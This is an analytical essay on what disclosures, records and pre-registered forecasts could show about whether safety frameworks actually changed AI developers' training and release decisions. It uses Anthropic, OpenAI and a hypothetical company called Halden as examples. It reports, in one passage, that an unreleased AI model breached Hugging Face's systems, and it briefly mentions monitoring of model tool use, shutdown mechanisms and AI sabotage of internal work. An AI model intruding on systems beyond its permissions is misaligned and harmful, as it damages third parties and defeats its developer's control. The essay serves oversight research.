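# Disclosures and records that could show whether safety frameworks changed AI developers' decisions

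## Safety frameworks and the decisions they are meant to govern

A safety framework is a policy published by a developer of advanced AI models. It sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for, which safeguards it must apply if it finds them, and who then decides whether training or release goes ahead. The dangerous capabilities are those that could contribute to disasters, such as helping with biological weapons, carrying out large cyberattacks or automating AI research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and the frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

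Each developer writes and applies its own framework, and may amend it. Outsiders can sometimes check whether a developer followed its framework, but they can seldom tell whether the framework changed the developer's decisions, because customers, regulators, competitors or staff may also have given it enough reason to test carefully or hold back a release.

### The parts of a framework

The core of a framework is its capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the developer is supposed to strengthen its safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, concerns known types of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious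 potential for catastrophic damage.

For models past that point, Anthropic commits to maintaining at least its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections. Separate models called classifiers screen the main model's traffic for dangerous content, and only trusted users get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and it maintains security controls. An accompanying recommendation for the whole industry is that a developer should be able to make a strong case that neither its products nor stolen copies of its model make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

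A developer must judge whether a model has reached the threshold that calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's first policy relied on tests that the company specified in advance. Version 2.0, of October 2024, instead required the company to argue that a model was still sufficiently far from the threshold, on the ground that fixed tests could miss new risks or be triggered too early. The reasoning is sensible, but the change gives the people who run the tests more discretion in interpreting the results and gives outsiders less to check those results against.

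The threshold for automated AI research leaves the most room for judgment. Anthropic regards it as crossed if a model could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. It also regards it as crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, or is expected to, and the doubling plausibly owes much to automated research and looks likely to lead to further acceleration. Because progress compounds, doubling the pace has a large effect. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times; at double the pace, two years of progress fit into one, and it grows 9 × 9 = 81 times. Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and also with the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Nobody can directly measure how fast research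 would have gone without the tools that researchers now use every day.

### From test result to decision

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, a body of senior internal staff, reviews the test results and proposed safeguards and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership decides and does not have to follow the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

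Decisions under a safety framework can come while a model is still being developed, as they did with OpenAI's Astra in the summer of 2026. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities, and this affected training even though OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes the evidence as preliminary. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, for two weeks on the latest models that it planned to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. It also extended its monitoring to all Astra activity involving tools, which added an estimated 20% to the computing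 needed for the monitored activity.

These measures were a real burden. But Help Net Security traces them to both the Astra finding and an incident in which a different unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The Preparedness Framework attaches consequences to a capability finding like the one on Astra. The breach would have given OpenAI reason to stop and tighten its controls even without a framework.

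In August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates back to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 18 November the company published safeguards for research, internal use and release, including training without an internet connection and a mechanism that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

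Anthropic's internal experts draft a Risk Report, which assesses the company's public models and its riskier internal ones, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, then make what Anthropic calls the "ultimate determination" on the assessment and on any development or release plans that depend on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to oversee the company, learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is necessary only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, that is, on the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other AI systems already pose. The chief executive and the officer also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Trust.

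Risk Reports come out every three to six months, not with every model, so the officer approves many decisions between reports, as they arise. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a goal, set in February 2026 and retired in October, under which the officer "can (and usually will)" allow temporary internal use of a new model before the audit of its behaviour is complete. Later Risk Reports were to examine those decisions.

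Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, its newest model as of mid-November 2026, while deciding whether the company had crossed the automated-research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the documents. In its *Risk Report* (2026) for August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. The non-profit evaluator METR, which had seen the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but called it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November, in the system card for Mythos 5.2 (the safety document that accompanies a model), Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold but called this assessment uncertain. The next day,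 Anthropic told the US securities regulator that the company had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's trajectory. Under Anthropic's policy, the finding calls for plans for stronger security, wider logging of AI development and deeper alignment testing, along with outside review if a Risk Report has significant redactions, but the policy contains no general duty to stop.

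Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests meant to alert staff before a model reaches them. The 2025 versions left approval to internal governance bodies and gave no single officer a role like the one at Anthropic.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

A year earlier the same finding would have met a different text. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) the company described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective from 24 February, dropped that commitment, which Anthropic had come to think counterproductive so long as competitors pressed on. In its place came a split between what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others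 and what it recommends to the industry, along with two new kinds of document. Williams and Freund compare the old and new texts in detail, and these are the main differences:

| Matter | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 and after |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause development and deployment | Delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| Security against theft of models by states | Anthropic's own commitment at higher capability levels | Recommendation to the industry |
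| Automated AI research | Two thresholds; at the lower one, a duty to make the case that risks are acceptable | One threshold, close to the old upper one; no duty to make that case |
| Future improvements | Broad standards for later levels, never clearly defined | Frontier Safety Roadmap: dated public goals that are not "hard commitments" |
| Published assessments | Reports on capabilities and on safeguards | Risk Reports, which also cover some internal models and give reasons for proceeding |

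Anthropic must still delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Anthropic concedes that it will often not know enough about other companies to tell whether either situation applies.

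The old commitment was less absolute than many readers thought. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards, and Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely. Still, a pause under the old text would have been easy to recognise, because the threshold, the missing safeguard and the stoppage would all have been on record. It would have been a clear candidate for an override, a decision in which a framework requirement prevails over the option the business side prefers. Since February 2026 Anthropic has published much more of its reasoning, but its policy has fewer points at which it must choose between the two.

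The rewrite also removed a threshold two weeks after Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed it. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) reported on its page of policy updates that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of the old research thresholds, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. The sequence does not prove anything about motive, but it shows how a developer can stay in compliance with its policy while changing what the policy requires.

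Four smaller revisions followed. Version 3.1, in April, clarified the new research threshold and made explicit that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it. Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May, version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 clarified that Anthropic would not count the research threshold as crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research while overall progress stayed level or slowed. Zinner was still working from version 3.4 in mid-November.

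The clarification in version 3.1 makes any later pause harder to interpret. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), announced a delay to the company's next model. Anthropic moved the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei presented the delay as a proactive step that no incident had prompted. The delay is costly and came in the same month as the threshold finding, but Anthropic was free to order it with or without a policy.

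### Compliance, counterfactual effect and risk

People who ask whether a framework "works" may be asking whether the developer did what its framework requires (compliance), whether it acted differently than it would have without the framework (the counterfactual effect), or whether that difference made harm less likely.

An auditor checks compliance by comparing the developer's decision with the framework's text. Finding the framework's effect means comparing that decision with the one the developer would have made without the framework, and finding the reduction in risk means comparing the expected harm under each. All evidence about what the developer would have decided without the framework is indirect, because that decision never happened.

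Compliance is the easiest of these to document, but a record of it may contain no information about D₀. In October 2024 Anthropic listed where it had fallen short in the policy's first year. Among other lapses, it had finished one round of evaluations three days past a three-month deadline and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval to six months. This disclosure shows that the company missed a deadline, but not what it would have tested, or when, if it had never set one.

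According to the archive of Roadmap goals, Anthropic undertook to check samples of its training data against the public document that describes how Claude should behave. It ran the check, found that this "surfaced nothing beyond what our existing review processes were already catching", and stopped running it routinely. This was a check on data and not a release decision, but a developer can also complete a promised check before a release and learn nothing new from it.

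Suppose a company called Halden has a framework that forbids releasing any model that can coach a novice through making a pathogen until filters cover every product. Halden tests a new model, finds that it crosses this threshold, switches on the filters everywhere and releases the model on schedule. It had built the filters a year earlier because its largest customer insisted on them, and it would have used them even without the framework. Halden complied fully, but the framework did not change what it released or when.

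By autumn the customer has left. The sales team wants to release the next model, which is also over the threshold, on 1 October without filters because they slow it down. The head of safety objects, citing the framework. After a week of argument, the chief executive moves the release to 20 October and puts filters on the consumer app but not on the interface that programmers use. Halden has now breached its framework, and an auditor would have to report that. But without the framework, Halden would have released the model nineteen days earlier with no filters. If would-be attackers turn to the programmers' interface or a rival's unfiltered model, the danger will be about the same even though the framework changed the decision.

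Suppose instead that no customer had asked for filters, and that Halden's engineers built them early because they expected the framework to block the spring release otherwise. The framework would then be the reason the filters existed. This is called anticipatory compliance. Staff adjust their plans in advance, so there is no override to record. Outsiders would see exactly what they saw before, a tested model with working filters, released on time.

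## What a record must show to count as evidence

Only records from inside Halden could show whether it built its filters for a customer or because of its framework. Outsiders rarely have even a compliance record. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes external assessments of compliance as limited so far, because most frameworks are recent, little information is public and no standardised audits exist. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) likewise finds it often unclear whether companies adhere to their frameworks, and argues for independent reviews. Such reviews would help show whether a company complies, but it can pass one without having changed any of its plans.

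### What a good compliance record leaves open

Political scientists had this argument about treaties in the 1990s. One school found that states mostly keep their treaties even when nobody punishes a breach, and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted the finding but disputed the conclusion in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996). They argued that most treaties require only modest departures from what states would have done anyway, so states gain little by cheating.

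They illustrate the point with a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts at home and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and counts equally few mistakes in both, although her own orchestras rehearse 75% less. She concludes that rehearsals make no difference. But an orchestra that rehearses less can switch from Mahler to easier music such as Haydn, so her comparison means little unless she accounts for the difficulty of the music.

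The counterpart of musical difficulty for treaties is what Downs and colleagues call depth of cooperation, which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe that baseline, so Downs and colleagues suggest two rough substitutes, the situation when the states signed and the trend in the years before. Several agreements that states kept look shallow by these measures. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had begun. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals that people associate with the Montreal Protocol came before its ratification.

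AI developers have more control than states over how demanding their commitments are, since each writes its own framework without having to negotiate the text. A spotless record could come from a company that kept demanding promises or from one that promised only what it already planned to do. Both rough baselines still apply. An analyst can ask which safeguards the company was already using when it adopted a clause, and how quickly it had been adding them. A clause can also gain depth over time. Halden's promise to use filters required nothing extra while its largest customer insisted on them, but it required a good deal after that customer left.

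Breaches can be more informative than a clean record. Downs and colleagues expect violations to suffer less from this selection problem. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty between the world wars, which they describe as both the most ambitious arms control agreement ever and the one with the most compliance problems. If a developer breaks a clause, that is some evidence that the clause demanded more than the developer found convenient, but not that the clause influenced the developer.

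### The four parts of an override

A case where a framework overrode what the company wanted would be much better evidence than compliance, because the conflict between them would be visible. Records would establish an override if they showed a dated plan that the business side preferred, a framework clause that conflicted with it, a different outcome, and grounds for ruling out other causes.

The record of the plan has to predate the dispute. Otherwise a company could describe any launch as later or more cautious than the one it claims to have planned. A launch calendar, a booking of computing capacity or a delivery date in a customer's contract would be enough, but not a manager's memory of having hoped for the autumn. How serious the plan was also matters. Halden's sales team may have asked for 1 October expecting to settle for 20 October, in which case the company was never going to launch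 on the earlier date. Evidence that somebody had committed money or staff to the earlier date would make this less likely.

An analyst then has to find the clause as it stood on the day of the decision. This requires a dated copy of the framework, because today's version may differ from the one that applied. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive framework versions and checked whether the developers' own accounts of each revision identified what had changed. The accounts missed 64% of the material changes by a strict standard, and 30% by a lenient standard that accepted any mention of the commitment or its general type. Three quarters of the changes that Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. Developers also replaced nine files with altered text while keeping the same web address or version label. The exact percentages deserve some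 caution, because a language model did the first round of coding and Zhu was the only human coder, but the need for a dated copy does not depend on them.

The framework must also be worded so that a plan could conflict with it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes two passages from one developer's framework. In the first, the company promises that "we will stop development" if a model reaches the critical risk threshold and the risk cannot be mitigated. In the second, it says that findings "might prompt discussions" in a central review. A launch plan can conflict with the first passage but not with the second, which only raises the possibility of a discussion.

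Even a strict clause applies only once somebody judges that the model has crossed the threshold. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic said it rewrote its policy in 2026 partly because crossing a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed it. If staff under such pressure place a model just below the threshold, the record will show no conflict between the plan and the framework.

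To establish a different outcome, an analyst should compare the release's date, users and safeguards with those in the plan. The date is the weakest evidence of the three, because launches slip for ordinary reasons. If Halden's last five launches each ran two to four weeks late, a delay of nineteen days is about what one would expect without a framework, and the filters on the consumer app are better evidence. An analyst who looks only at dates could also miss a real effect. Suppose the framework adds three weeks of work, and a rival's announcement leads Halden to cut three weeks from something else. The model would still come out on the planned day.

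### Ruling out the other causes

The influence of law is becoming the hardest to separate from the influence of the framework. As Zhu explains, California requires large developers to publish a framework, and to publish any materially modified version with a justification within thirty days. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must maintain a framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office. A developer may therefore keep a promise in its framework mainly to satisfy the regulator. Better evidence would come from a developer following framework requirements that no law imposes, or from decisions it made before the law applied.

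Incidents can also make it hard to tell whether a framework changed a decision. OpenAI's halt, for example, followed both the Astra finding and the Hugging Face breach. The framework made a difference if it took both to cause the halt, but not if the breach alone would have been enough. A statement that both played a part fits either case, so an outsider would need more specific evidence, such as messages in which managers discussed stopping after they learned of the breach but before they learned of the finding.

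Product quality is easier to check than reputation as a reason for a delay. Bug lists, test scores and engineers' notes should show whether the model was ready on the planned date. Concern about reputation leaves fewer documents, but the company's treatment of other hazards offers a comparison. If it regularly holds back products over embarrassing failures that its framework does not cover, the same concern may also explain a delay over a failure that the framework does cover.

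Halden's head of safety might have opposed the October launch even without a framework to cite, and the chief executive might have listened. Her record in earlier disputes would help show whether the framework mattered. If she lost several arguments of similar weight on subjects outside the framework and won this one, the clause probably gave her leverage. A deeper difficulty is that cautious people tend both to write demanding frameworks and to delay launches, so a company's caution could explain both without the framework having caused the delay. *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (Van Evera, 1997) illustrates this kind of error with sales of mittens and snow blowers, which rise together in the northern United States because winter causes both.

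### Testing an explanation within a single case

Few records will supply all four parts. Historians and political scientists face similar gaps in the evidence when they try to explain a particular war, and they use process tracing, a method for studying causes within a single case. The investigator writes out the chain of events that each competing explanation implies, then looks for evidence at each link. For an override at Halden, the chain would be a test result, a judgement that the model is over the threshold, somebody invoking the clause, a change in the launch plan, and a release that differs from the one planned.

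According to Van Evera, how much a piece of evidence can prove depends on the certainty and uniqueness of the prediction it tests, both of which are matters of degree. A prediction is certain if the evidence must exist when the explanation is true, and unique if no other explanation would lead us to expect the same evidence.

A hoop test uses a prediction that is certain but not unique. In Van Evera's example, a murder suspect who was out of the state on the day of the killing must be innocent, but being in the state does not prove guilt, because many innocent people were there too. Timing provides a hoop test for an override. Suppose Halden's chief executive moved the launch on 12 September. If the test that put the model over the threshold finished on 28 August, its result may have caused the move, but every other explanation that fits those dates also remains possible. If the test finished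 on 20 September, its result cannot have caused the move. Someone might still argue that staff moved the launch because they foresaw the result, but that would be a claim of anticipatory compliance and would need its own evidence.

In a smoking-gun test, the prediction is unique but not certain. A suspect seen holding a smoking gun moments after the shot is very probably guilty, but a suspect nobody saw with a gun may also be guilty. At Halden, the equivalent would be minutes from 12 September showing that the sales team presented its plan to launch on 1 October, the engineers confirmed that the product was ready, the head of safety objected under the filter clause, and the chief executive rejected the date for that reason alone. Such minutes would be strong evidence of an override, but their absence would not rule one out, because executives settle many things in conversation.

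Some evidence can settle whether a claim is true or false, as film from a bank's security camera can convict the robbers and clear everyone else. A complete, tamper-proof log of launch decisions would be nearly as decisive if an outside reader could see all of it. Most evidence can only weakly support or weakly undercut a claim, and Van Evera calls tests of this kind "straws in the wind." A press release in which a company credits its framework for a delay is one example.

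Evidence that seems conclusive can turn out to be weak. Some historians treat a meeting in December 1912 between Kaiser Wilhelm II and his military leaders as proof that the German elite was plotting a major war. Their critics reply that the Kaiser often vented his anger by saying things he did not mean. An executive's email refusing a customer early access "because of our safety policy" is open to similar doubt, because the executive may be using the policy as a polite excuse when the real reason is a shortage of chips.

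How much a missing override record shows depends on how likely the company was to make and release one. Van Evera describes a similar case, a dispute over whether American leaders conspired to start the 1898 war with Spain so they could seize the Philippines. Their diaries, letters and official archives don't mention a plot. That is strong evidence against one if conspirators would have written about it, but weak evidence if they would have taken care not to.

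### A worked example in odds

Bennett (2014), in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*, observes that the four kinds of test draw informally on Bayesian logic. Bayes' rule makes this reasoning exact by requiring numbers for how likely each piece of evidence would be if the explanation were true and if it were false.

odds after the evidence = odds before × (likelihood if true ÷ likelihood if false)

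Suppose a launch happened later than planned, and an outsider initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the framework changed it. The odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The company then publishes an announcement that cites the framework. Companies like to credit their safety policies, so such an announcement would be likely either way. If its probability is 0.9 when the framework changed the launch and 0.6 when it did not, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 gives about 0.64, which is a probability of 0.64 ÷ 1.64, or about 39%.

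Next the outsider obtains a dated log showing the plan that the company overrode and the clause that blocked it. The likelihood of obtaining such a log if the framework changed the launch is only 0.4, because even a real override would often leave no log that an outsider could get. Without an override, the likelihood is 0.04. The ratio of 10 raises the odds to about 6.4 and the probability to about 87%. The log raises the estimate this much because it would be hard to explain without an override, even though an outsider was never very likely to obtain it.

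This calculation assumes that, if we already knew whether the framework changed the launch, seeing the announcement wouldn't make the log any more or less likely. That assumption fails if the same team prepared both for publication.

The same reasoning applies to silence. Suppose that companies publish one real override in ten and never publish a false one. The probability of silence is then 0.9 if there was an override and 1 if there was none. An outsider who thought an override was 30% likely should lower that estimate only to about 28% after hearing nothing. As long as companies usually keep real overrides to themselves, silence is almost no evidence that frameworks fail.

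All these inputs are invented, and the result depends on them to varying degrees:

| Change to the example | Resulting probability |
|---|---|
| Announcement as before, but a search finds no log | about 29% |
| Announcement and log, but the log's likelihood without an override is 0.2, because the announcement's authors also prepared the log | about 56% |
| Announcement and log, starting from 10% instead of 30% | about 63% |
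| Silence, where companies publish nine real overrides in ten | about 4% |

The last row supports a duty to publish. If companies had to disclose nearly every override, an outsider could learn a great deal from a year with none. The row on shared authorship is relevant to how logs reach outsiders. If a company decides what story to tell and then chooses which logs to release, those logs lose most of their value as evidence, even if they are all genuine.

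### When staff adjust in advance

The standard for an override misses anticipatory compliance, where people change their plans because they expect the framework to block them. This leaves no event to find and can even affect which products a company attempts. For example, a team at Halden might drop an idea for a biology assistant in its first week because everyone assumes the safety review would stop it, and the idea would never reach a launch calendar.

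Much of a framework's influence may be meant to come before any formal decision. Anthropic has described one purpose of its policy as "an internal forcing function", meaning that the company hoped the policy would compel it to treat safeguards as important. If engineers respond by building the safeguards in time, the formal decision to proceed is easy. A company with an ineffective framework and a company whose staff have fully internalized a strict one could therefore both go years without an override, and counting overrides would not distinguish them.

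Competition law gives a rough sense of how large an unseen effect can be. Authorities rule on proposed mergers, but firms also learn the rules and change their proposals. VoxEU's *Deterrence in EU merger policy* suggests that the direct effects of merger control may be only the "tip of the iceberg". Deloitte tried to measure the rest in a 2007 survey of legal professionals for Britain's Office of Fair Trading. For every merger the authorities blocked or modified, according to VoxEU, firms abandoned or altered about five others. The true ratio may be higher, because the survey covered only cases in which firms had taken outside legal advice.

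The ratio does not apply to AI, because a merger authority is independent of the firms it regulates and can block a deal, whereas a developer enforces its own framework and can amend it. The survey also relied on lawyers' reports, and no one observed the abandoned deals directly. But a researcher could use the same method at an AI developer by interviewing product managers, engineers and safety staff, who would know about abandoned plans. The researcher could ask them, in confidence, what they had dropped or redesigned because of the framework and what they would otherwise have done.

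Documents could then support or undermine their answers. Early drafts of a product plan might include a release without filters that later drafts omit. Budgets would show when the company began to pay for the filters, and staffing requests might include the reason. The dates of these records matter most. If spending on filters rose soon after Halden adopted the clause, and before any customer or regulator had asked for them, the framework is a plausible cause. If the spending came first, the clause may only have described an existing plan.

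Reasons given in funding requests need careful reading, because people who want money cite whatever is likely to get it. An engineer who had wanted better filters for years would probably mention the framework in her next request. Stronger evidence would be that managers refused her request before the company adopted the relevant clause of the framework, then approved one for much the same work at much the same cost afterwards. Her enthusiasm would be unlikely to explain the change, since she wanted the filters both times, but a new law or a recent incident could.

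Removing a clause allows a similar comparison. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped radiological and nuclear risks, along with its references to cyber operations, and Williams and Freund note that the new text gives no explanation. If the policy had been sustaining work on those risks, the budgets and staffing for that work should have fallen after February 2026, relative to work on the biological and chemical risks that remained. If they held steady, that would suggest something else was sustaining the work. A fall would be harder to interpret, since Anthropic may have removed the categories because it already considered them less pressing, and would then have cut the work anyway.

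## Forecasts and release plans filed before the tests

Halden's old drafts and budgets would help an investigator reconstruct what the company might have done without its framework. Halden could avoid much of that work by recording its expectations before it tests a model, in a form nobody can alter later. This is called pre-registration. An AI developer could pre-register a forecast, a rule for interpreting the test results and two release plans.

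The forecast would give the probability that a model will cross a particular threshold by a given date. This would show whether the company expected its framework to hinder a release. If Halden put the chance at 5%, its managers probably planned the launch as if the framework did not exist, whereas at 70% they had good reason to start building filters.

The reading rule would state which score counts as crossing the threshold, how hard testers must try to draw out the model's abilities, and who judges a borderline result. The first version of Anthropic's policy (Anthropic 2023) included such a rule, which counted a model as showing early signs of self-replication if it succeeded on 50% of a listed set of tasks. If a test proved too strict, Anthropic would pause training, design a new test and amend the public policy before resuming. Anthropic gave up prespecified tests in 2024 partly because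 the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. A company could meet that objection by filing its rule a few weeks before each round of testing.

One release plan would follow the framework. The business side would write the other, describing the launch it would choose if the company had no framework but still had its legal duties and contracts. Both plans would give the launch date, users, safeguards and cost. The business side's plan would record what the people in charge of the launch intended.

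### Sealing and opening the file

Before testing starts, the developer gives the file to a trusted party, such as an audit firm, which records the date and keeps the file sealed. The developer then runs the tests, applies the rule in the file and makes its decision. After the launch, the holder opens the file, and an outsider compares the plans with what happened. The holder also needs a date for opening the file if the model never launches, or it could stay sealed for good.

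A developer unwilling to share its plans with anyone could publish a cryptographic hash of them instead. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, changing even a comma produces a different one, and nobody has a practical way to find a second file that produces the same string. Halden could publish the string in February and the file in August, and anyone could check that they match.

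If the file held only a whole-number percentage, an outsider could find it by hashing every number from 0 to 100, so Halden should add a long random number to the file. Halden could also publish ten strings for ten different forecasts and reveal only the one that came true. A public register would prevent that if the company eventually had to open every entry. The main advantage of a trusted holder is that it can release the file even if the company refuses to, which is impossible with a hash alone.

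In its 2025 policy, Anthropic described an arrangement close to a sealed filing. The company said it was unsure how to set a specific threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It kept a confidential list of the abilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, and planned to share the list with government AI safety institutes and an industry body. A recipient that kept dated copies could check whether the list had changed between a test and the verdict on its results.

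### A 70% forecast and two launch dates

Suppose that on 1 February Halden files a forecast that its next model has a 70% chance of crossing the pathogen threshold in tests ending on 31 May. The business side's plan is to release the model on 1 July without filters. The framework plan is the same if the model stays below the threshold, but if the model crosses it, the release moves to 12 August, with filters on both the consumer app and the API.

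The usual way to grade a forecast like this is the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If the model crosses the threshold, Halden's 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it does not, the forecast scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

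A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If Halden made ten independent forecasts of 70% about events that really had even odds, seven or more would still come true about 17% of the time. *Declare and Justify* (2024) notes that there may not be many generations of models before they become dangerous, so forecasters may never build up a track record.

The two release plans, by contrast, could be informative the first time Halden uses them:

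| Test result under the filed rule | What Halden does | What an analyst could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed (score 0.09) | Releases on 12 August with filters everywhere | The framework probably changed the launch, unless something else held it up |
| Crossed (score 0.09) | Releases on 1 July with filters everywhere | The framework cost no time but may have changed the safeguards |
| Crossed (score 0.09) | Releases on 1 July without filters | Halden breached its framework, which had no visible effect on the launch |
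| Crossed (score 0.09) | Declares the model below the threshold and releases on 1 July | Halden abandoned its reading rule after seeing the result |
| Not crossed (score 0.49) | Releases on 1 July without filters | Nothing about the framework's effect, because the two plans were the same |
| Not crossed (score 0.49) | Releases on 12 August | Something other than the threshold caused a six-week delay |

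Launches of models below the threshold also show Halden's usual delay. If those models come out an average of 15 days after the business side's date, an analyst should attribute only about 27 of the 42 days in the first row to the framework. The filing would still not rule out other causes for those 27 days.

### What registration did in medicine

Medical researchers have used a version of this procedure for decades. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers declare the main outcome they will use to judge a treatment. Before that, a team could measure many outcomes and emphasize whichever came out best.

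*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none were registered before publication, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published in 2000 or later, all were registered before publication, and only 2 (8%) found a significant benefit on that outcome.

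The best evidence that registration contributed to this fall is that 12 of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome. If the researchers could have chosen the main outcome after seeing the results, nearly half of these trials might have reported a success.

Kaplan and Irvin also considered other explanations. The later trials did not face tougher comparisons, since 64% tested the treatment against a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones. Industry involvement was common in the later trials but should have made positive results more likely. A shortage of promising new drugs is an unlikely explanation, because nearly all the trials tested treatments researchers had already studied. Better routine care is harder to rule out, since it leaves a new treatment less room to help. The Institute was also more involved in running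 the later trials. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall.

Their list of trials gives further reasons for caution. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or the condition of the arteries, which are usually easier to improve than rates of death or heart attack. Only four of the 25 later trials had a main outcome of this sort. Twelve of the later trials received their first funding before 1997, so nobody could have entered them in the registry when they began. Low success rates are also common in very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reports that only 33 of 120 significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome.

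The 12 trials with benefits elsewhere are the most relevant to AI developers. Like a trial, a round of dangerous-capability tests produces many results, and a company that decides afterwards which ones matter will often find some that suit it. Halden would also have to file before its staff saw any early scores.

### A security standard that changed eight days before a release

The file should also include a dated copy of the framework, because a developer can change it shortly before a release. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it deployed with ASL-3 protections.

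The earlier text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". According to Anthropic's changelog for the new version, the standard now excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. A footnote defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

Anthropic called this a "minor revision". It argued that the weapons threat at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) than through theft. The few employees capable of stealing a model therefore added little risk. For automated research, the company said the main worry was an AI system sabotaging work inside the company, which could happen without theft.

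Critics replied that outsiders did not know how many employees the exclusion covered, and that it was large if most technical staff could request access to the relevant systems. The standard still promised protection against organised criminals, who often break in by taking over an employee's account. Critics also thought Anthropic was underestimating the risk of theft. Somebody might steal a model for its commercial value and then let it spread. A model that could do a junior researcher's job would be valuable to a less careful developer.

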